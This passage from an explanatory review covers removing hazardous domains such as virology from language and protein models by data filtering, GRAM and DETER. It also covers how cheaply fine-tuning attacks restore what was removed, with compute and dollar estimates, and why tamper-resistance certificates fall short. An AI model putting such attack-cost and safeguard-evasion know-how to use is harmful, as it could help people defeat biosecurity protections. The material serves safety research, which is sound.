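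Filtering too much is easier to correct than filtering too little. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer who has filtered too much could train the missing material back in and offer that version to approved users, while the public gets the filtered one. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer and still expensive for an attacker. Since both would do the same training, the difference would have to come from the developer's advantages in data and computing power. The data advantage shrinks wherever the removed documents are easy to find on the public web.

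## Separating or suppressing a domain during training

A developer who filters the training data gets a single model with fixed gaps in its knowledge, and changing those gaps requires more training. Two methods published in 2026 use the hazardous text instead of discarding it. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) lets the model learn from that text but steers much of the learning into parts of the model that the developer can later delete. DETER keeps the text out of ordinary training and periodically uses some of it to push the model away from the domain.

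### Earlier work on gradient routing

Training software calculates a gradient for each weight in a model, which is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error on the current text. Ordinarily, any text can change any weight, so what a model learns about viruses ends up spread through its weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues restricted which weights a given text could change in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They added spare neurons to a small model trained on children's stories, steered the learning from stories about forests and trees into those neurons, and deleted them after training.

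A developer who can label the forest stories could filter them out, and with complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. But when only some of the forest stories had labels, routing removed more than filtering, because the spare neurons also took up much of what the model learned from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that neurons that already predict a topic well reduce the error on similar text, which leaves the rest of the model with less to learn. Routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories.

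They also tried virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing only 20 tokens, including "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons those tokens were routed to worsened the model's predictions on all text, so they repaired it with a little fine-tuning on web pages and then retrained it on two threat-related biology papers. Its error on such papers was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for web pages. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the score barely changed the result, so the deleted neurons had learned more than those tokens.

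*Beyond Data Filtering* improved the technique and called it selective gradient masking. Its 254-million-parameter model was trained on Wikipedia, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer reserved for biology. After the reserved parts were deleted, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's biology ability, compared with 13 million for the unlearning method RMU and 85 to 92 million for two data filters. Masking was therefore about as durable as filtering, but it used 5 or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

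### How GRAM divides a model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several hazard domains in one model. Large language models are Transformers, stacks of layers that each contain a block of neurons known as an MLP. GRAM keeps a large core MLP in every layer and places a small extra one beside it for each domain. The extra MLPs for virology, taken across all the layers, form the virology module. The output of each layer's MLP block is

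h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

Here h_in is the set of numbers entering the block, E₁ is the core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the extra MLPs, one for each of the N − 1 domains. Each m is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and m₁ is always 1. To remove virology, the developer sets its switch to 0 in every layer and deletes the weights of its MLPs.

The label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model make the prediction and which learn from it. In the table, "core" means the core MLPs and all other shared weights, such as those for attention. The percentages are the settings for the main experiment.

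| Batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Every part in use |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core in 50% of batches |

The random module trains the core to work with or without an active module. Without this step, a small test model did noticeably worse on general text whenever a module was switched on.

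So the core learns directly from some of the virology text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes a simpler version in which the general weights stay frozen. But in the version Roland and colleagues tested, the public model would keep a core that had trained on virology papers. The design doesn't guarantee that deleting the module will have the same effect as never training on the domain, so that claim has to rest on measurements.

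### The compute ratio

Those measurements use prediction error, which is hard to compare across subjects and model sizes. Error falls quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, so a small difference late on can represent a great deal of computing. Roland and colleagues therefore convert errors into training time. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and fit a curve, L_d(s), to its error on domain d after s training steps. Read backwards, the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular error. If ℓ(M, d) is the final error of model M on domain d, the compute ratio is

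CR(M, d) = L_d⁻¹(ℓ(M, d)) / L_d⁻¹(ℓ(baseline, d)).

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and a model with virology removed predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 12,000. The second model's compute ratio on virology is 0.6. A developer wants a ratio near 1 on general text and on the domains it keeps, and a low ratio on the domains it removes.

A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has 60% of the baseline's virology knowledge, because much of what makes a virology paper predictable is grammar and general science, which a model can learn from other text. In a few sentences that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, removing a module raised the error mostly on specialist words such as "latency" and "fission" and barely on ordinary ones. An average over whole papers could therefore hide a large loss of specialist knowledge or the survival of one dangerous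 protocol.

### Four domains in one model

The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text from educational web pages, code and scientific papers, plus text from four domains. The domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a specialised or private codebase. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that a model without the virology module wouldn't score badly just because it had never seen a journal article.

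Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with no domains and four that each kept a single domain. Data filtering needed a separate training run for each version. GRAM produced all five from one run, using the same compute as the baseline. Its versions roughly matched the filtered models on general text, kept domains and removed domains.

A simpler method did the same. The developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of add-on weights, for each domain. This is attractive for open release because the public version is an ordinary filtered model. GRAM did better when several domains were active at once. With all four modules active, its virology score stayed the same, while adding four LoRA adapters together made every score worse. A developer that only wants to give a biosecurity laboratory access to virology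 might not need GRAM.

All of these scores measure how well a model predicts text, and predicting cybersecurity papers is a long way from breaking into a network.

In the fine-tuning test, the attacker had only 512 passages, about 0.5 million tokens, for each removed domain and could train on them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be maximally uncertain about a domain, lost most of its effect. The test is good at detecting knowledge that a method has only hidden, because a few examples are usually enough to bring it back. It is much less informative about how much training it would take to teach the domain again. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger budget to recover part of the removed ability, even from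 a filtered model.

That limit is easily left out when people describe the result. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, used its newsletter to promote an op-ed by Judd Rosenblatt, who co-wrote the paper. According to the newsletter, he wants the United States to build the world's most capable open-weight model with dangerous capabilities stripped out, and he points out that GRAM "held even when attackers tried to train it back in". The quotation omits the size of the attack GRAM withstood, which was half a million tokens.

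### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data. The filter treated unlabelled text as general text, so the model learned hazardous material from it. GRAM turned on every module for an unlabelled batch and updated all the weights. In models with 400 million parameters, the average compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

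Absorption would explain this. The virology module already predicts virology well, so it takes up most of what the model learns from an unlabelled virology paper. *Beyond Data Filtering* measured the effect by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. When up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as it would have from 2% or less of that text.

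Developers never have perfect labels for a web-sized collection, so this matters more in practice than a tie with filtering under ideal conditions. But the experiment hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It might catch journal articles and miss forum posts, in which case the module would never be trained on forum posts. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question. The scores were also measured before any fine-tuning attack.

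A later paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), used labels with systematic blind spots in 8-billion-parameter models. It routed learning into adapters on already pretrained models and targeted bad behaviour picked up during reinforcement learning. Its results are encouraging about blind spots in general, but it didn't test whether virology knowledge stays out of a core throughout pretraining.

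### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the four-domain experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data with model size. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. With both methods, the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, and general performance stayed near the baseline. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones gain more from specialist text and so lose more when it is missing.

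These results are for versions that kept virology and removed the other three domains, so they aren't direct evidence about removing biology from larger models. The two largest sizes had one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the kept domain was above the trend. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how their software combined gradients, which made the modules learn more than intended.

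The trend is also relative to each model's own baseline. Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed domains than smaller ones in absolute terms. A capability threshold is absolute, so a model can fall further behind its baseline with each increase in size and still get closer to the threshold, because the baseline rises faster than the gap grows.

Larger models recovered less under attack, but the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every size. That was 1.3% of the text in each domain at 800 million parameters and about 0.2% at 5 billion. Anthropic writes that getting round the protection became relatively harder and more expensive with scale. The experiment shows that an attack of fixed size achieved less on larger models, but nobody measured how large an attack would be needed to succeed at each size.

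### Several releases from one training run

With four modules, one GRAM run can produce 16 versions of a model, since each module can be on or off. The two that matter most to an open-weight developer are a public version without any domain that crossed its threshold and a fuller version kept on the developer's servers for vetted users. Roland and colleagues suggest this use. The developer has to delete the excluded modules before publishing the public version, because anyone who downloads it could turn a disabled module back on.

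This weakens one objection to a requirement that covers several hazard domains. A data filter can already remove several domains in a single training run, but GRAM also lets the developer test the complete model, see which thresholds it crosses, and delete only the modules for those domains. If crossing the biology threshold also triggered the requirement for chemistry and cybersecurity, the developer would have to delete three modules instead of one.

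The complete version is also nearly the unfiltered comparison model that the rule's trigger needs, and it comes at no extra training cost.

The developer still has to decide before training which domains get modules, though adding more seems to have little downside. In a test on children's stories, going from 4 removable topics to 20 left general performance about the same but made removal somewhat less complete. GRAM also doesn't strengthen refusals, so it wouldn't be enough to meet a whole-model requirement.

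If the vetted version's virology module leaked, someone could probably plug it into the public version, because the two share a core. In the 800-million-parameter model, that module has 49 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at the usual precision. A filtered model has no separate module to steal, although a LoRA adapter would carry the same risk.

Users can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, as they can with filtered models. One reply to this concern, in a comment posted with Roland and colleagues' summary of GRAM, is that the developer of a closed model could spot someone feeding the model large amounts of virology, and that processing so much text uses the attacker's computing time. Only the point about computing time applies to open weights.

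GRAM has not been applied to any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues warn that building it into a production system would take significant effort. They also don't know whether training a GRAM model to follow instructions and hold a conversation would strengthen or weaken the separation. Almost every model people use has had such training, so this is probably the most urgent gap in the evidence.

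### DETER: suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi set out to beat filtering, whereas GRAM aims to match it. They took medicine as the forget domain and removed the most medical documents from a web collection until 20% of the tokens were gone. Their method, DETER, trains normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps it takes one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the next token of a text less likely, the reverse of normal training. The 50 normal steps that follow repair most of the damage to other subjects.

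Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to harm general ability, and attackers can undo it quickly. At 521 million parameters, applying it after pretraining made the filtered model only 1.06 times as hard to retrain, while spreading it through pretraining made the model 13.5 times as hard to retrain. The extra steps add about 2% to compute and a third to a half to memory use.

Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker needed before a one-billion-parameter model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. They also measured how much each method raised the model's error on the correct answers to exam-style questions.

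| Method | Tokens to recover | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

DETER's 20-fold advantage over document filtering came with a modest loss of knowledge the model was meant to keep. Error on biology rose by 0.59, slightly more than with document filtering and much less than with token filtering. On the usual logarithmic scale, this increase means that the model gives each token of a correct biology answer about 55% of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it, compared with about 64% under document filtering. Error on general web text rose by only 0.01.

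The advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3-fold at 113 million parameters to 4-fold, 13.5-fold and then 20-fold at one billion. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used a gentler setting for the largest.

The multiple looks less impressive in absolute terms. Two million tokens is perhaps a few hundred research papers and 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The attack took about 50 fine-tuning steps, and every method in the study failed within the attacker's budget. The measure also somewhat overstates DETER's advantage, because it is based on how well the model predicts medical articles. When the attack continued to 16 million tokens, DETER still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model, as its designers intended, but it no longer had a lead over token filtering.

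In one of Glarou and Jaggi's side experiments, a regulator who tested only the model as released would have preferred the worse version. Training software tracks running averages of past gradients to smooth its adjustments, and DETER keeps separate averages for learning and for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi merged them in a small model, its medical knowledge appeared to collapse, with an increase in error more than 20 times as large as with separate averages. Nearly all of that extra error vanished within the first few steps of an attack, and merging the averages also did enormous damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

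*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes preparing a model before release so that later fine-tuning fails to teach it a forbidden domain.

DETER has so far suppressed only one domain at a time, using a harmless stand-in for a hazardous one. A rule covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would require suppressing all three in the same training run. If each domain needed its own step in every 50, the extra compute would be only about 6%, but no one has checked whether suppressing one domain would interfere with suppressing the others, or how much ordinary science the model would lose. DETER also produces a single model, so a developer who wanted a fuller version for vetted users would have to train it separately or teach the domain back to a model built to resist learning it.

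## How cheaply fine-tuning restores a removed domain

An attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to undo Glarou and Jaggi's method as to undo filtering, but a multiple like that doesn't show who can afford the attack. When a developer removes a domain from a model, it is easy to run together three claims:

- The model's capability in the domain is low at release.
- Restoring the capability costs more than undoing unlearning would.
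- Restoring it costs more than the attackers of concern can manage.

The filtering experiments suggest that filtered models have little capability in the removed domain at release, and Rathi and Radford's tests suggest that restoring it takes more fine-tuning than after unlearning. But a domain-specific requirement concerns what an attacker with a stated budget can get out of the model. A filtered model therefore fails if fine-tuning within that budget takes it over the threshold, even if it scored low at release.

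### Filtering viruses out of protein models

The most thorough test of recovery so far used protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn from millions of these strings by guessing hidden letters, and researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are easier to retrain than the leading chatbots because they are much smaller.

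Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard for biological models. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out sequences unique to viruses and all sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) summary of the protein study, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights.

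In that study, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained 23 models from scratch. They copied the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, one model learned from a public collection of about 50 million sequences, and the others learned from the same collection after one of these filters:

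| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The filters are nested, so each removes everything the narrower ones remove. The team used two further tiers, one for viruses on biosecurity control lists and one for influenza A alone, only to sort the test proteins. At 3 billion parameters, the team had the resources to train only the unfiltered model and those with the two broadest filters.

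Filtering made models of every size worse at guessing hidden amino acids in viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 nats. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised the error by 0.161 nats, about 1.6 times as much.

In another test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The score measures how well the rankings agree with laboratory measurements, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. At 3 billion parameters, the tier 1 filter lowered the average score on 31 viral experiments by 0.124 and left the average on 186 non-viral ones almost unchanged. At 150 million parameters and below, filtering had no clear effect on this test. In a third test, the models predicted which parts of a protein that are far apart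 in its sequence touch when it folds. At the largest size, filtering lowered the score on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it slightly on the rest.

The effect of filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viruses than the filtered ones. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the tier 1 model's rose by 0.071, so the filter prevented nearly two-thirds of the improvement. But the filtered models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, so a large enough one could cross a threshold set at a fixed level of ability.

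Most of the loss came from one virus family, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model with the tier 1 filter, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in prediction error, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. They also accounted for more than half of the drop in the mutation score, despite making up only 6 of the 31 experiments. This was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the mutation score had fallen. The family that includes dengue also showed a large drop, but over just three experiments. Influenza's family showed almost no drop (0.018 over nine experiments).

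Filtering probably reduced performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered models were best at them. ESM-2 models viral proteins fairly poorly in general, and a filter can't remove an ability the model would have lacked anyway. A regulator who read only the average could easily conclude that the filter had reduced the model's performance on influenza proteins.

### What recovery cost

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that tier 1 had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size, and measured the computing this took. At the largest size, guessing amino acids took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to recover. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can do up to 989 × 10¹² operations a second, and they assumed that training would use 34% of that. The time on one chip is then

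24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds, or about 20 hours.

At $4 an hour, that comes to $79. The table applies the same rates to the other sizes, using models with the tier 0 filter.

| Model size | Cost to recover at guessing amino acids | Cost to recover at ranking viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
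| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The costs are ranges because the team tested each model only at intervals during the attack. For models below 3 billion parameters, the amino acid figures come from the group of viruses on which performance took longest to recover, mostly viruses of unknown type and viruses that infect bacteria. Performance recovered sooner on the viruses that worry biosecurity specialists. At 650 million parameters, it had recovered on influenza A and most other human viruses by the first check, for $2 or less, and it recovered on the pathogens from the control lists for $4 to $6.

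At the end of the attack, the recovered models still trailed the unfiltered ones on some individual experiments, and at 650 million parameters their error on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. An attacker would hardly notice these differences, because after further training on laboratory data, a recovered model and an unfiltered one scored within 0.001 of each other on new viral experiments.

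Larger models needed more fine-tuning tokens to recover the removed domain, which is the most hopeful result for filtering. They learned more from each step but started further behind their unfiltered counterparts. As a share of pretraining, the fine-tuning required also grew with model size here, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank in their language models. The direction of the trend may therefore depend on the kind of model or on how much data each size gets.

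Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of recovery could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. As the model grew 4.6-fold, from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, that cost rose 3- to 6-fold, roughly in proportion. If that continued, it would not reach $10,000 until about 380 billion parameters. This is a long extrapolation from single training runs, and the models trained for less than a third as long as the original ESM-2. The gap on viral proteins was still widening when training stopped, so a fully trained model might be somewhat more expensive to restore.

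### The price of attacking a filtered language model

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four runs, or 34 chip-hours. They allow close to 10 chip-hours for a single run that updates all the weights, since this takes longer than a LoRA run. At $5 per chip-hour, that run would cost $50.

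The 17 hours could also be the length of each run, which would make the bill $170. That may explain the estimate of about $200 in the essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. But the number of operations required supports the earlier, lower figure. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One chip at the efficiency assumed for the protein models would finish in about 10 hours.

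All of these figures are for the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which did not fully undo the filter, so the experiment does not show that $50 is enough to reverse the safeguard. The true cost for that model is unknown, though even ten times as much would be only $500.

In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI says it doesn't expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on an arbitrary amount of good data, but hopes filtering will be enough against "data-scarce actors". Maiwald and colleagues say their estimate applies only if the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

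### Evo 2 and its missing viruses

Evo 2 is a useful test because its developers filtered its training data for safety and then published the model. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, researchers can show that fine-tuning improves the model's performance on viruses, but not how much of the lost ability it restores.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The finding that 50 steps can restore a filtered capability comes from one experiment, in which they fine-tuned the model on a genus of viruses, leaving out one species, and then measured how well it predicted that species' DNA. Within 50 steps, it predicted that DNA about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. This took 0.72 hours on an H100,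 or about $3 at the price used above.

Species in the same genus are close relatives, so this was an easy case. When Wei and colleagues left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, the training helped much less. In one family, 1,000 steps improved prediction of the missing genus by about 20%, but it was still worse than prediction of the harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

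Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 ranks mutations in human viruses. Fine-tuning it for 28.9 hours on an H100, which cost about $116, raised its correlation score from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out viruses, but both scores are low. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and say their findings don't show a real-world threat.

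Some of the signal was present without any fine-tuning. A simple statistical model fitted to Evo 2's internal activity, using several thousand measured mutations as examples, scored 0.159. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter failed to keep out all the relevant knowledge. But part of the score must come from the examples themselves, because the same procedure scored about 0.10 when applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had not trained on DNA sequences.

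Black and colleagues fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses. The model's predictions improved much more on those genomes than on 12 viruses held out for testing. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better, fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the viruses used in the fine-tuning, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on the held-out viruses. The latter result was not significantly better than the 3.73 of a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria.

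They also tested whether the fine-tuned Evo 2 could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies. That virus was absent from both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. The model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A purpose-built tool scored 0.8, so an attacker with that goal would do better to use that tool than Evo 2.

The skill needed for this kind of attack is falling. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black had an AI engineer with no background in biology repeat the Evo 2 experiment with the help of a coding agent. It took a weekend and about $760. As in the original, the model improved greatly on the viruses it trained on, but its gain on unseen ones was not statistically significant. The original team spent several weeks on the work, but comparing the two times overstates how much the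 agent helped, because the engineer also had another group's published training code, which the original team didn't have. Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk from the result low because better public models already exist.

### Whether data is the real obstacle

*Deep Ignorance* responds to these low prices by arguing that good data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP papers and test questions cost over $200,000 to make. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help to put together something comparable.

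The $200,000 figure is weak support for this, because it covered an exam as well as a collection of papers, and the papers were published research that someone else had already funded. Data that was very expensive to produce can be almost free to obtain. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train, while the structures it learned from, which are in a public database, cost about $12 billion to produce.

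Viral sequence data has been easy to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding and preparing sequences from their estimate because most of the relevant data is public. Black and colleagues withheld their dataset as a precaution, but the coding agent in the later experiment assembled a similar one from public sources.

The evidence is better that an attacker needs data close to the target. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect bacteria did little to improve its performance on human viruses, and training on one genus transferred poorly to another. In the protein models, filtering out some virus families did little harm to performance on the rest, which suggests that the models learn each family mostly from its own sequences. Restricting access to new data on a dangerous family might therefore protect against models that haven't been built yet. Righetti and colleagues support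 such restrictions for the most worrying new datasets. They suspect that data is a strong bottleneck for new harmful capabilities, but say that real uncertainty remains.

Training on data that a filter allows can restore part of the capability the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral experiments, the training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

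This evidence doesn't settle the question for language models. A virus's genome is a complete, standard record that anyone can copy. But a novice would need a chatbot to help with tasks such as fixing failed experiments, and much of that knowledge may never have been written down. An attacker would have to find people who had done the work and get them to record what they know. The WMDP papers worked better than the text the filter discarded, which suggests that data quality matters somewhat, but *Deep Ignorance* tested only fairly harmless datasets.

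### What a certificate of tamper resistance would have to prove

Testing can show that particular attacks failed, but a regulator might prefer a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has tried. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing all information about a domain from a model does not provide this guarantee, because an attacker may not have to teach the model that domain from the beginning.

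Let τ(M, A) be the number of training updates that attack A needs to bring model M's error on the forbidden task down to some chosen level. A certificate is a number c, worked out from the model before release, such that

c ≤ τ(M, A) for every attack A that the certificate covers.

So the certificate has to hold against the fastest of those attacks. To be useful, it also has to guarantee that an attack takes well over one update. Converting that number of updates into a cost would require counting any preparation the attacker does beforehand.

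Rosati and colleagues give the example of a model with a single weight, a. Its input X is either +1 or −1, its output is aX, and the forbidden answer Y always equals X. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the output is 0 for every input and carries no information about Y. The error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, and the model gets every answer right.

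The example works because the information measure describes the model's current output, whereas relearning speed depends on how the output changes when the weights change. The input already contained everything needed for the task, and one adjustment connected it to the output. A language model trained on data filtered for virology is loosely similar. Its training data may have contained no virology papers, but it has learned language, chemistry and general biology. How quickly it can learn virology depends on how much that background helps. Filtering records don't measure this, so even proof that a developer removed every relevant document would not establish a minimum for how much fine-tuning is needed to restore the domain.

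A real certificate would have to guarantee a limit on how much progress an attacker could make at each point in the attack, including after the first updates had changed how the model learns. Rosati and colleagues list some of the mathematics this might require but don't provide such a certificate for a language model.

Rosati and colleagues also challenge *Deep Ignorance* directly. In their experiments on its published models, the filtered model's advantage in resisting fine-tuning disappeared or even reversed. The experiments used only 293 updates and three runs per condition, compared with about 10,000 steps in the original attack, so the results don't establish what would have happened over the longer attack. The researchers write that the conclusion "concerns these runs and budget", and describe their result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering. Elsewhere they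 suggest that this kind of pretraining "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect", a broader claim than these short experiments can establish.

### Which attackers the cost would stop

A cost barrier stops only people who cannot afford to get past it. The essay on tamper resistance points out that anyone who can afford to make and spread a biological weapon is unlikely to give up over a $10,000 computing bill. Many of the people that bill would stop would also lack a laboratory, and any of them could download a copy of the model that a richer group had already altered.

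Breaking a safeguard also gets cheaper over time. The essay calculates how much it must cost to break a safeguard today for the cost to still be $10,000 in three years. The answer is about $27,000 if only hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year, and about $700,000 if better algorithms also cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 a year. The larger number is probably too pessimistic for a model that is already public, since the estimate of algorithmic progress comes from training new models from scratch. But better algorithms would let an attacker train a comparable model without the safeguard, and the essay treats the cost of doing so as the upper limit on the protection any safeguard can provide. It puts the original cost of training Evo 2 at about $10 million.

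Fine-tuning can therefore restore what filtering removed from protein models on almost any budget a regulator might choose. No accepted test connects scores on viral proteins to the risk of harm, so nobody can yet say whether the recovered models would cross a meaningful threshold, but if they stayed below it, filtering would not be the reason.

For language models, the claim is unproven. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker could spend at least $1 million on computing. The fine-tuning run that the *Deep Ignorance* filter partly withstood would have cost about $50. A developer who wanted to rely on filtering to meet a domain-specific requirement would therefore need to test it against a far larger attack, with data chosen by experts in the field.

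## Where a hazard domain ends and what legitimate users keep

Experts choosing the data for such an attack would first have to decide which data belong to the hazard domain. That decision also determines what the developer filters out, what the tests measure and how much knowledge of virology a vaccine researcher can expect from the public model.

### Drawing the line by topic or by example

The simplest way to define a hazard domain is to use the topics of an existing test. *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio, whose questions cover six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons, reverse genetics (building a live virus from a copy of its genome), enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors and a mixed group called "expanding access". Viral vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, and many gene therapies and some vaccines depend on them. The test also provides a way to measure success,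 but its scores can't show whether the topics were the right ones. *Deep Ignorance* states that a real release needs a precise boundary and that the study didn't try to solve this problem.

A classifier applies the line between hazardous and ordinary text to documents that no expert has read. It learns from labelled examples, so where the line falls depends on the labeller. In *Deep Ignorance*, a language model labelled the web pages. It was told to mark borderline text as threat-related and to lean that way for technical text about COVID, which probably put a good deal of ordinary pandemic research on the hazardous side.

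Sometimes the experts can't tell the developer what they know. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier for nuclear questions that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic wrote hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The agency checked the results against its own judgement without revealing classified details. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. This classifier screens conversations, but a developer could check a filter for training data in the same way.

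One classifier can also cover several domains. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used one to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. This cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its useful abilities.

### BioTIER's three risk sets

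A rule with a single cutoff treats general virus research and instructions for evading biosecurity checks alike if both fall on the hazardous side. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, proposes three grades instead. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, and expert reviewers had to approve each one by consensus.

| Set | Prompts | Examples of topics | Who should get answers |
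|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Evading DNA synthesis screening, obtaining live high-risk viruses | Only researchers checking the safeguards |
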